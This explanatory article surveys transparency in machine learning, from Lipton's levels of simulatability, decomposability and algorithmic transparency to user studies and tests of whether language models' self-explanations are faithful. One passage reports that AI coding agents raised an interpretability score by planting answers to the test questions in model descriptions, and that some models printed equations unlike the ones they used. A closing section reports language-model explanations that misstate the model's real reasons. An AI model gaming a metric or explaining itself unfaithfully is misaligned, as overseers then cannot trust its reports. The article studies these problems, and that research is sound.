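# Levels of transparency in AI systems: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, and who needs which

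## What makes an AI system opaque, and where the three levels come from

In machine learning, transparency is the degree to which a person can understand how a system works. Its opposite is opacity, and people commonly call an opaque system a black box. The subject became more important as hospitals, banks and courts began to rely on systems whose rules no programmer had written. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) observed that researchers used the word "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining it. Lipton distinguished three notions of transparency, which later writers have treated as levels.

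### Models, parameters and training

A model is a rule that turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a probability of death. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule. In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, developers collect many past inputs with their correct outputs, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those outputs from the inputs. The procedure does this by setting numbers inside the model, called parameters.

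An invented example will make this concrete. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die, and training produces this model:

log-odds of death = −4 + 0.03 × age + 1.2 × (low blood pressure) + 0.8 × (confusion)

This formula and its numbers are invented for illustration. Age is in years, and each of the other two inputs is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival, and it can always be converted back into a probability between 0 and 1. For a confused 70-year-old with normal blood pressure, the sum is −4 + 2.1 + 0 + 0.8 = −1.1, or a risk of about 25%. The parameters are the four fixed numbers −4, 0.03, 1.2 and 0.8. Statisticians call this a linear model because it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

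A decision tree consists of questions, such as whether the patient is over 65, and each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. A neural network consists of many small calculating units in layers. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the standard description, in which each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights. Training starts with initial weights, measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Developers then test the finished model on examples they kept out of training, called the test set.

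Developers choose a model's general form, training procedure and data, but training usually sets the weights. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traced both the appeal and the difficulty of machine learning to this fact. Training can find subtle solutions that a programmer would probably have missed, but the developers may then be unable to say what any particular weight contributes to the result.

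### Why anyone asks for more than accuracy

Lipton argued that people want to understand a model, even one that scores well on the test set, when its training objective differs from their real aim. Training typically minimises error on past cases, but the people who use the model usually want something else as well, which they often cannot write as a formula. An employer, for example, wants a hiring system that is productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics.

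One of Lipton's examples comes from work on pneumonia by Caruana and colleagues, who described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so a test set from the same records would have confirmed the model's accuracy. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Lipton gave a simpler case in the 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. If the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs, an image classifier may label every orange object a basketball and still score well on held-out pictures from the same set.

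The mismatch can also appear after a model goes into use, because people respond to it. Lipton noted that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, the same kind of model as the pneumonia formula above, citing interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not make them better able to repay. A readable model does not remove the problem here, and may make the score easier to manipulate.

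Lipton considered trust a vague reason for wanting to understand a model, though people often give it. If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, good test results are enough and understanding adds nothing. If trust means willingness to hand over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. Doctors lose little by relying on a model that errs only where they would have erred themselves. But if a model misses cases any doctor would catch, there may always be some benefit in keeping a doctor to check it, even if the model is more accurate overall.

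Lipton's account seems right for most of these cases, though it fits some demands better than others. Developers can sometimes add the missing aim to the training objective, an approach Lipton recommended researching. When this works, it closes the gap without anyone having to understand the model. But a loan applicant whom a bank turns down may want the reasons so she can dispute them, even if the model serves the bank's aims perfectly. Lipton discussed then-new European rules that let people contest automated decisions, and argued that a useful explanation would have to contain claims that could be shown to be false. Little published research on interpretability addressed that need.

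### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorted the proposed remedies into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output, given afterwards by a person or a program, that need not describe how the model reached it. Common forms include a written explanation, a display of similar past cases, and a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. A doctor who reads the invented pneumonia formula has transparency, while one who sees only the figure of 25% and the records of three earlier patients whom the model scored alike has a post-hoc explanation. Lipton did not regard the division as absolute, since some post-hoc techniques try to establish what particular parameters do.

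Developers can add post-hoc explanations to an opaque model without giving up any accuracy, but a plausible explanation may be false. Lipton described a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. The researchers had trained the second model to match explanations given by human players, so its commentary could be convincing without being faithful to the first model's choices. People's explanations can mislead in the same way. Lipton pointed to evidence that virtues cited in admissions decisions, such as "leadership", often disguise racial or gender discrimination. The process by which people make decisions may be quite separate from the process by which they explain them.

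Lipton distinguished three levels of transparency, which apply to the whole model, its parts, and the procedure that trained it. Simulatability means that a person can work out the output from an input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure behaves and what it will converge to. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a definition first and then show that the model meets it. Lipton also warned against giving up predictive power too readily, because a hospital that insists on transparent models to win doctors' confidence may end up with worse care.

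Later writers have sometimes changed these meanings. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, numbered the notions as the first, second and third level of transparency, which suggests a ranking that Lipton did not propose. They also described algorithmic transparency as understanding the procedure a model uses to generate its output. Their example is a model that finds the stored case most similar to a new one and copies its label. That procedure is easy to follow, but the model carries it out when making a prediction, whereas Lipton's notion concerns training. The difference matters to anyone who has to retrain a model on new data and wants to know in advance whether the result will be sound.

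### Opaque to whom

All of these definitions are relative to a person, because what counts as "reasonable time" or an "intuitive meaning" depends on who is doing the work. Philosophers of science had already made a similar point about computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik described such an element as a step or state that the person can cite to explain another step or the final output. Humphreys added a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where the person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys considered most simulations essentially opaque because their calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

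On this definition, the invented pneumonia model is opaque to a nurse who sees only a risk figure on a screen, and transparent to the statistician who fitted it. It may stop being opaque to the nurse if she reads the formula. Zednik concluded that no computing system is opaque in itself, and that different people need to know different elements of it. A bank teller who enters data into a loan-risk system needs to know what the inputs are and which output to pass on, while the engineer who has to improve the system needs to know what happens between input and output.

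Read strictly, the definition makes a process opaque to anyone who does not know every relevant element of it, although Humphreys allowed that one could also define partial opacity. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considered the definition too narrow and proposed treating opacity as a tendency to resist both knowledge and understanding. A person might know every weight in a network and still not understand why it gives the answers it does. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objected that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the person's limitations. If so, better education will not remove it. This is a serious objection to some accounts of where opacity comes from, but one can still ask who can follow a given system.

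A person can also know a model completely and still not know what happened on a particular occasion. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm functions as a whole, how programmers realised it in code, and how the program actually ran, including the hardware and the input data. Suppose the hospital's computer enters 0 whenever a patient's age is missing. If the confused 70-year-old's age is missing, the model gives log-odds of −3.2 and a risk of about 4% instead of 25%. Even someone who knows the formula by heart would need to see the input data to notice this kind of failure, which Lipton's three notions do not cover.

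### Three sources of opacity

In the 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell examined where opacity comes from. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which adapts Burrell's scheme to AI governance, lists its three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the gap in technical skill between people who write code and people who do not, and the way machine-learning algorithms operate at scale. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell did not define opacity itself. Still, opacity from scale is close to what Humphreys meant by the term.

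Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. If a company sold the pneumonia formula as a service and withheld its four parameters, the hospital could not check a calculation that takes a minute with a calculator. *From inference to prediction* (2026) notes that companies keep code, data and weights secret, which prevents outsiders from evaluating their models.

Lack of skill can make a system opaque even when nobody is hiding anything. Even if the company printed the formula in its manual, a doctor unfamiliar with log-odds couldn't tell whether −1.1 is a high or low risk. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to users who lack the abilities needed to examine it.

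Scale makes an AI system opaque even to experts with full access. Engineers can inspect the millions of weights in a neural network that reads chest X-rays, but the weights interact in such complicated ways that, as Zednik noted, knowing their values does not let anyone predict how the network will transform a given image. Stein and Raidl separated two gaps in the engineers' knowledge. The engineers do not know what real-world patterns the trained network has encoded, and they do not fully understand how the weights changed during training to produce it. Publishing more of the system would not be enough to fill these gaps, because they remain even for engineers with complete access to the training process.

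The same holds for large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Schliesser (2026) argued in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that neither users nor engineers can currently follow the steps that lead to an output as it is produced, and that it is far from obvious they could always do so afterwards. Schliesser was especially concerned with what follows an accident. Air-crash investigators work back from flight recorders and wreckage to a cause, but investigators of a failure involving a language model may establish that its output contributed without being confident which instructions or internal states produced it.

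Burrell separated these sources of opacity because they call for different remedies. A contract can oblige a company to disclose its parameters, and a course in statistics can teach a doctor to read them, but neither will do much about a network that its own developers cannot follow. People also need different information about a system. An engineer who retrains the pneumonia model every winter can use facts about training that would not help a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient, or the patient's daughter, who wants to know why her father was sent home. One question, then, is which of the three levels, if any, each of these people needs. The other is whether the hospital may ethically use a system that has none of the three solely because it has performed well, or whether doing so would fail the people whose care depends on it.

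## Simulatability: whether a person can work through the whole model

Lipton described simulatability as a person's ability to contemplate the entire model at once. To spell out what this involves, Lipton wrote that the person should be able to take an input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". But a person can complete a long calculation line by line without ever having the whole of it in mind.

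The invented pneumonia model is simulatable by either standard. For a patient aged 70 with low blood pressure and no confusion, age contributes 0.03 × 70 = 2.1, low blood pressure contributes 1.2 and confusion contributes nothing, so the log-odds are −4 + 2.1 + 1.2 = −0.7. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power −0.7 gives odds of about 0.50, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a risk of about 33%. This takes a minute or so with a calculator, and the formula is short enough to read at a glance.

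### The entire model, the person and the time

The whole model has to include every calculation between the patient's record and the output. If the value for confusion came from a neural network that read the nurses' notes, a person could still do the sum above, but it would be only the last step of a much longer calculation. Combined models raise the same problem. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), a forerunner of the 2016 paper, Lipton pointed out that developers typically combine hundreds or thousands of decision trees to match the accuracy of other methods. Even if each tree fits on a page, a person would have to work through all of them to simulate the model.

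Lipton wrote only of "a human". Murdoch et al. (*PNAS*, 2019) specified the person for whom the interpretation is intended, and required that she be able to "internally simulate and reason about" the whole decision process for any input. Taken literally, "internally" rules out pen and paper, and few doctors could turn −0.7 into 33% in their heads. Slack, Friedler and colleagues were more lenient in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They recruited people with at least a high-school education, gave them worksheets with a blank for every product and sum, and suggested using Google's search box for the final step. The choice of tools matters as much as the person, since anyone allowed to run the model on a computer can get its output.

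Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argued that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several factors of ten. That is still a wide range, since three factors of ten separate one minute from almost 17 hours. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient may have a minute. Slack and colleagues gave the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check the arithmetic behind a client's risk score, and she could reasonably spend a day on it. Neither could work through a network with a billion weights, because a single prediction would take about 32 years at one multiplication per second.

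### Size of the model and length of one calculation

Lipton suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. Decision trees show the difference. Each question has two possible answers, so the number of end points can double with every level. A tree for assessing patients that is ten questions deep can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points and 1,023 questions, but no patient meets more than ten of them. A nurse could therefore work out one patient's result in a minute or two, which is enough to check that result, and still have little idea how the tree treats everyone else. A hospital that wants to know whether the tree mishandles any group of patients has to examine the whole tree.

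The table compares this tree with the pneumonia formula and three harder cases, all invented. It leaves out the final conversion to a probability.

| Model | Size | Steps for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia formula | 4 parameters | 6 multiplications and additions |
| Tree ten questions deep | up to 1,023 questions | up to 10 questions |
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | 10,001 parameters | 20,000 multiplications and additions |
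| List of 300 if-then rules | 300 rules | 1 to 300 checks |
| Neural network with 3 inputs and 4 units in one layer | 21 parameters | about 35 simple steps |

At five seconds a step, the large linear model would take about 28 hours per patient. The calculation is much shorter if most inputs are zero. If the inputs are 10,000 possible diagnoses and a patient has twelve of them, a person only has to add twelve weights and a constant, but the whole model is still far too large to contemplate. Picking out the largest terms does not always help either. In the 2015 article, Lipton asked whether a few prominent inputs would faithfully describe a model with a million inputs, such as one built on genetic data, if the evidence were spread across all of them.

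A computer reads the rule list from the top and stops at the first rule that fits, so one patient may need a single check and another 300. Rule 200 applies only to patients who fit none of the 199 rules above it, so nobody can interpret it alone. Belle and Papantonis pointed out that a very large number of simple rules would prevent a person from working out the decision by thought alone. But Murdoch et al. considered a shorter list easy for non-technical readers to understand quickly. Its seven if-then rules, drawn from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, predict who will have a stroke within a year.

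The small neural network takes a few minutes to work through with a calculator, far less time than the large linear model. Belle and Papantonis noted that a network with no hidden layers between the inputs and the output could also be simulatable. The pneumonia formula is such a network, because it weights the inputs, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the total. It is equally easy to work through whether one calls it a linear model or a neural network.

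This is why Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A large enough member of any of these families can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The conclusion follows directly from the definition, but researchers still sometimes argue from a model's form. De La Cruz, Garnica and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable hypoglycemia prediction models through dynamic structured grammatical evolution*, produced rules that predict whether a diabetic person's blood sugar will soon fall too low. They called the rules "inherently simulatable" because they consist of if-then-else statements, and reported no test of this on patients or doctors. One patient's rule has two conditions, of which this is the first:

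2 × glucose now − glucose 10 minutes ago − (steps 15 minutes ago ÷ glucose 5 minutes ago) < 86.861

Suppose glucose was 90 ten minutes ago, 85 five minutes ago and 80 now, and the patient's watch recorded 170 steps. The left side is 160 − 90 − 2 = 68, so the condition holds. The other condition, about calories burned, is no harder to check. De La Cruz and colleagues were probably right that a person can work through this rule, but that is because the rule is short. They limited the depth of their expressions to keep them explainable. Without such a limit, an if-then statement could run to hundreds of terms.

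*One way to think about ML transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a different worry about the definition. It argued that if a person can reproduce everything a model does, the model cannot be better at the task than a person. A commenter replied that training might discover a radically simple rule that nobody had known but people could easily follow. The reply seems right, since a doctor with the seven-rule stroke list may predict strokes better than she could without it, even though she can carry out every step. The worry is more serious for tasks that no short rule handles well.

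### Calculating an output and foreseeing it

Someone who knows the pneumonia formula can foresee some of its results without doing the full sum. Low blood pressure counts for as much as 40 years of age, since 1.2 ÷ 0.03 = 40, so a 30-year-old with low blood pressure has the same predicted risk as a 70-year-old without it, if neither is confused. With other models, a person may be able to calculate every output but foresee very little without doing the calculation.

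Slack and colleagues printed a worksheet for a small neural network that shows how this happens. The network has two inputs, a and b, 25 parameters, and two layers of three units each. Every unit gives 0 if its total is negative. With a = −85 and b = −17, the calculation ends in a total of −4.78, which means "no". If a changes to −89, two units in the first layer give new results, but all three units in the next layer still give 0, so the final total and the answer stay the same. A person who repeats the calculation will discover this, but would have had trouble predicting it. In the pneumonia formula, by contrast, four more years of age always add 0.12.

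For any b between −200 and 200, the network outputs "yes" if a is above a point slightly below zero, and "no" otherwise. All 25 parameters do little more than check whether a is negative, and a person could fill in the worksheet correctly many times without noticing this. In the experiment itself, people calculated the outputs of small networks correctly more often than chance, but did not do detectably better than chance when predicting the output for a changed input.

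A person can also predict some of the behavior of a model that she could never work through in full. If the linear model with 10,000 inputs has a positive weight for smoking, she knows that changing this input from 0 to 1 will raise the predicted risk, whatever the other 9,999 inputs are. A nurse who has seen thousands of a system's risk figures may learn to guess the next one without having seen any of the system's parameters.

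The word "simulatability" now covers both working through a model and predicting its outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. A network with billions of weights could do well on that definition, because a useful post-hoc explanation might be enough, but no person could work through the whole network, as Lipton's definition requires. Anyone who reads that a model is simulatable therefore needs to know whether people worked through its parameters or predicted its outputs from an explanation.

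### Whether either ability amounts to understanding

Suppose the hospital gives a clerk the formula −4 + 0.03a + 1.2b + 0.8c without telling her what the letters stand for. For a = 70, b = 1 and c = 0 she gets 33%, and she gets every other case right too. She can also predict that changing b from 0 to 1 will have the same effect as raising a by 40. She still doesn't know that the answer is a patient's risk of death. Slack and colleagues put their participants in a similar position by using artificial data and letters for inputs, so that nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject.

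The clerk resembles the man in a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) recounts. The man, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and receives Chinese characters. He follows a manual in a language he understands and hands back other Chinese characters. His replies may be convincing although he understands none of them. Searle wanted to show that a computer could run a successful program without understanding anything, but the example also shows how little a person may learn from carrying out a procedure.

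*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) relates Searle's example to Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with it. A computer only acts in accordance with its program. By this standard the clerk, unlike the computer, follows a rule, because she understands the instruction to multiply by 0.03. But she does not know what the numbers refer to.

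That doesn't matter if, for example, the hospital wants to check that its computer does the sum correctly. The clerk can do that, and she would catch a mistyped weight. But she would not have caught the fault in the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described, which gave asthma patients a lower risk of death, because a negative weight on an input called d would look to her like any other number. A doctor who knew that d stood for asthma might immediately ask how asthma could protect anyone. The clerk's case also counts against the claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that a simulatable model is always decomposable.

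The LessWrong post proposed a stricter test that might seem closer to a test of understanding. A person studies a model for a few hours, then has to operate it with pen and paper, without her notes. The author meant this to exclude networks whose weights nobody could memorise, and to admit methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to try out many possible continuations. A person could learn that method and apply it on paper, however slowly. But the clerk would pass this test too, since she has only four numbers to remember. A commenter suggested that the real distinction was how far one can compress a model, and the author agreed that the ideas were similar.

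### Attempts to turn simulatability into a score

The simplest scores are counts, such as the number of terms in a formula or the depth of a tree. Lipton connected simulatability with the lasso, a training method that sets many weights in a linear model to zero, which shortens the formula. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula that fits the data, as also aiming for simulatability. These counts take very little computation, but they can't be used to compare different types of model. For example, knowing that a tree has depth ten and a formula has ten weights doesn't tell us which is simpler.

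Slack and colleagues instead counted the operations a program performs to produce one output. In one of their trees, an answer at depth 5 took 17 operations and one at depth 10 took 32. The count puts trees, formulas and networks on a single scale, but it measures only the length of one calculation, so a path of ten questions gets the same score whether the tree has 11 end points or 1,024. It also treats all operations alike, although most people find it easier to compare two numbers than to multiply decimals. In the experiment, accuracy on decision trees fell as the count rose, but accuracy on the other models showed no clear trend.

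Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, derived a score from people's answers. They collected 334 responses to an online survey about randomly generated formulas. One question gave the formula (5x₁ + 1) ÷ cos(x₂ − 3.14), set x₁ to 8 and x₂ to 6.28, and asked which of four numbers was closest to the output. (It is −41.) Other questions concerned a formula's behaviour as one variable changed, for instance whether it stayed within bounds. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

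score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

A formula's size is its total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include square roots and cosines, and they are nested when one is applied directly to another, as in the cosine of a square root. The pneumonia formula for the log-odds has a size of 13 and six operations, all arithmetic, so it scores 79.1 − 2.6 − 3.0 = 73.5.

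Judging by the weights, a single cosine seems harder for a reader than several additions, a difference that a simple count of terms would miss. But the score explained only about half of the variation in the survey results. It also mixes two of Lipton's notions, because Virgolin and colleagues meant the questions about changing variables to measure decomposability but pooled all the answers. The score does not extend to large models either, since the linear model with 10,000 inputs would score about −17,900 on what should be a percentage scale.

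In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the human reader with a language model. It is given only the printed description of a trained model, which is scored by the share of questions about it that the language model answers correctly. Of the 200 questions, 43 ask for the trained model's output on a particular input. On questions held back from development, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, while TabPFN, a neural network that predicted far more accurately, scored 0.17. Singh and colleagues then had AI coding agents invent models that would both predict well and score highly. Many did, but some got high scores because their printed descriptions included answers to the development questions.

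Singh and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how well the score reflects what people can read. Some of the models also printed a simplified straight-line equation but used a more precise calculation to make their predictions, so a reader who followed the printed equation correctly could still get a different answer from the model's.

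## Experiments on whether people can predict what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new case. Researchers test this in two ways, which Doshi-Velez and Kim called forward simulation and counterfactual simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, even if she thinks that output is wrong. In their version of counterfactual simulation, she also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one.

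Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the counterfactual test. They changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to run on a large scale than collecting people's own edits. Later studies of language models use this version. With the invented pneumonia formula, a forward test might ask for the risk of a 60-year-old with low blood pressure. A counterfactual test might tell a nurse that a confused 70-year-old has a 25% risk and ask what it would be if he were not confused. (It is about 13%.)

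An explanation can be the model itself, such as a printed formula, or a post-hoc account of a black box. Slack and colleagues used worksheets that showed people the model itself. Participants did best with decision trees and consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than about 100 operations. Nobody saw a tree or a formula that long, so the length of the calculation may have mattered more than the type of model.

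A person can score well on either test without understanding the model. If a model that reads chest X-rays is right 90% of the time, a radiologist who ignores it and reads every X-ray correctly will predict 90% of its outputs. A high score therefore means little unless we know how well the same person would have scored by giving her own answers.

### Apartment prices with the formula in view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people gain from seeing a model's formula. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. One version of the model had two inputs:

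price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version added six inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the numbers in the formula (the clear display), while others saw only the inputs and the prediction (the black-box display). The two versions and two displays made four groups. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used apartments for which both versions gave the same figure. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

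In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best. The test statistics and group sizes imply that they beat the average of the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a large effect. People who saw the formula with all eight inputs and their weights did worst. Seeing it made them less accurate than people who saw no formula, even though it takes only eight multiplications and is therefore still simulatable in Lipton's sense.

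The researchers had also expected people to follow the clear two-input model more closely than the black-box model with eight inputs. They found no detectable difference, although participants in the first experiment reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following the clear model more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments its predictions were more accurate than those of the people who adjusted them.

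The last two apartments had odd layouts. The researchers invented one, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula prices it at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people with the black-box display, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the researchers found no detectable difference in how far people departed from the model's price.

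The table shows how this result for the three-bathroom apartments varied across the four experiments. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of the clear display on correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse by about 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American ones | Worse by about 0.3 |
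| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates of all prices before seeing the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; a warning for half the participants | Worse by about 0.4 without the warning; no detectable difference with it |

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's figure. Someone who goes from $1.0 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.4 million has moved halfway. Again, people did not give detectably more weight to the clear two-input model than to the black-box model with eight inputs. This time, however, the clear display did not make them worse at correcting the odd prices.

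Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the exception. People who had already priced an apartment themselves might have noticed its odd layout before the formula could distract them. Or the harm in the earlier experiments might have come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Participants in those experiments had just guessed the model's prediction, and those who knew the formula had guessed high.

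The fourth experiment didn't ask participants to guess, but the harm still appeared, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. Half the participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, the clear and black-box groups gave nearly the same answers for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the groups differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the numbers in the formula had overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment. The results fit this explanation, but none of the experiments measured attention directly.

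Seeing a formula can sometimes help people find errors. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartments because they could see that the model put too much weight on bathrooms, and they noted that a black box would have made this harder. They had time and were looking for faults, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The experiments used only linear models of house prices and recruited people without regard to expertise, so the results may not apply to, for example, doctors using a risk score.

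### Explanations of black boxes

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people simulate neural networks too complex to work through by hand. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted each network's outputs, first without explanations and then with them.

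Hase and Bansal chose test cases on which the network was wrong half the time, so someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. They also required a prediction for every case. In the forward test, they used different cases for the explanations and the predictions because some explanations reveal the output.

Of the five kinds of explanation, only two clearly helped. LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points. Explanations that showed a similar stored example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by almost 10 points. Even these results are not very secure, because Hase and Bansal made twenty overlapping comparisons, and about one would probably have passed the usual statistical threshold even if no explanation worked. Participants' ratings of how well each explanation showed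 the reasons for an output did not predict whether they would answer counterfactual tests correctly.

One movie review shows that an explanation can be relevant without helping people predict the output. The network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The researchers then replaced several words, including "bittersweet", and the output became negative. The explanation meant that the network would probably call the review positive if it contained that word, but gave no information about what it would do without it. Only 7 of 13 predictions of the new output were correct.

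Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) had more opportunity to learn because they could edit texts and watch how the model's outputs and explanations changed. Their predictions on new texts were still only slightly better than guessing, with or without explanations. This held even for linear models, which many researchers assume people can understand.

### Language models' explanations of their own answers

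A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary prose, but it is hard to tell whether the explanation is faithful, because nobody can directly observe the model's true reasons. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations with counterfactual simulation. They asked people whether a model's answer and explanation logically implied an answer to a related question, then checked whether the model gave that answer. They left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer.

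Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without explanations. In a typical pair, the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up was whether it could outrun a sports car. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, which is worrying for anyone who shows explanations to users.

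Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. GPT-4.1 was already more accurate without explanations, so it had less room to improve. These gains overstate how much the models' predictions improved, because the models could reply that they could not infer an answer, and Hong and Roth counted that reply as wrong. On one set of questions, GPT-4's explanations raised the share that GPT-3.5 attempted from 44% to 77%, while GPT-3.5's accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 81% to 85%. The volunteers had to answer every question, which may partly explain why they gained so little.

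The models that Hong and Roth explained, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, were already old when the study appeared in January 2026. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of people, for instance whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the answers for similar people who differed in one or two details. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

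gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37% (4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy), depending on the model that gave the explanations. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

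Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2's answer was to go straight on, based on a stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve, whereas a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would choose to go straight on again.

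Some predictions fail because a language model may randomly give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, for Qwen3-32B, even someone who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78%. The explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for some but not most of the shortfall.

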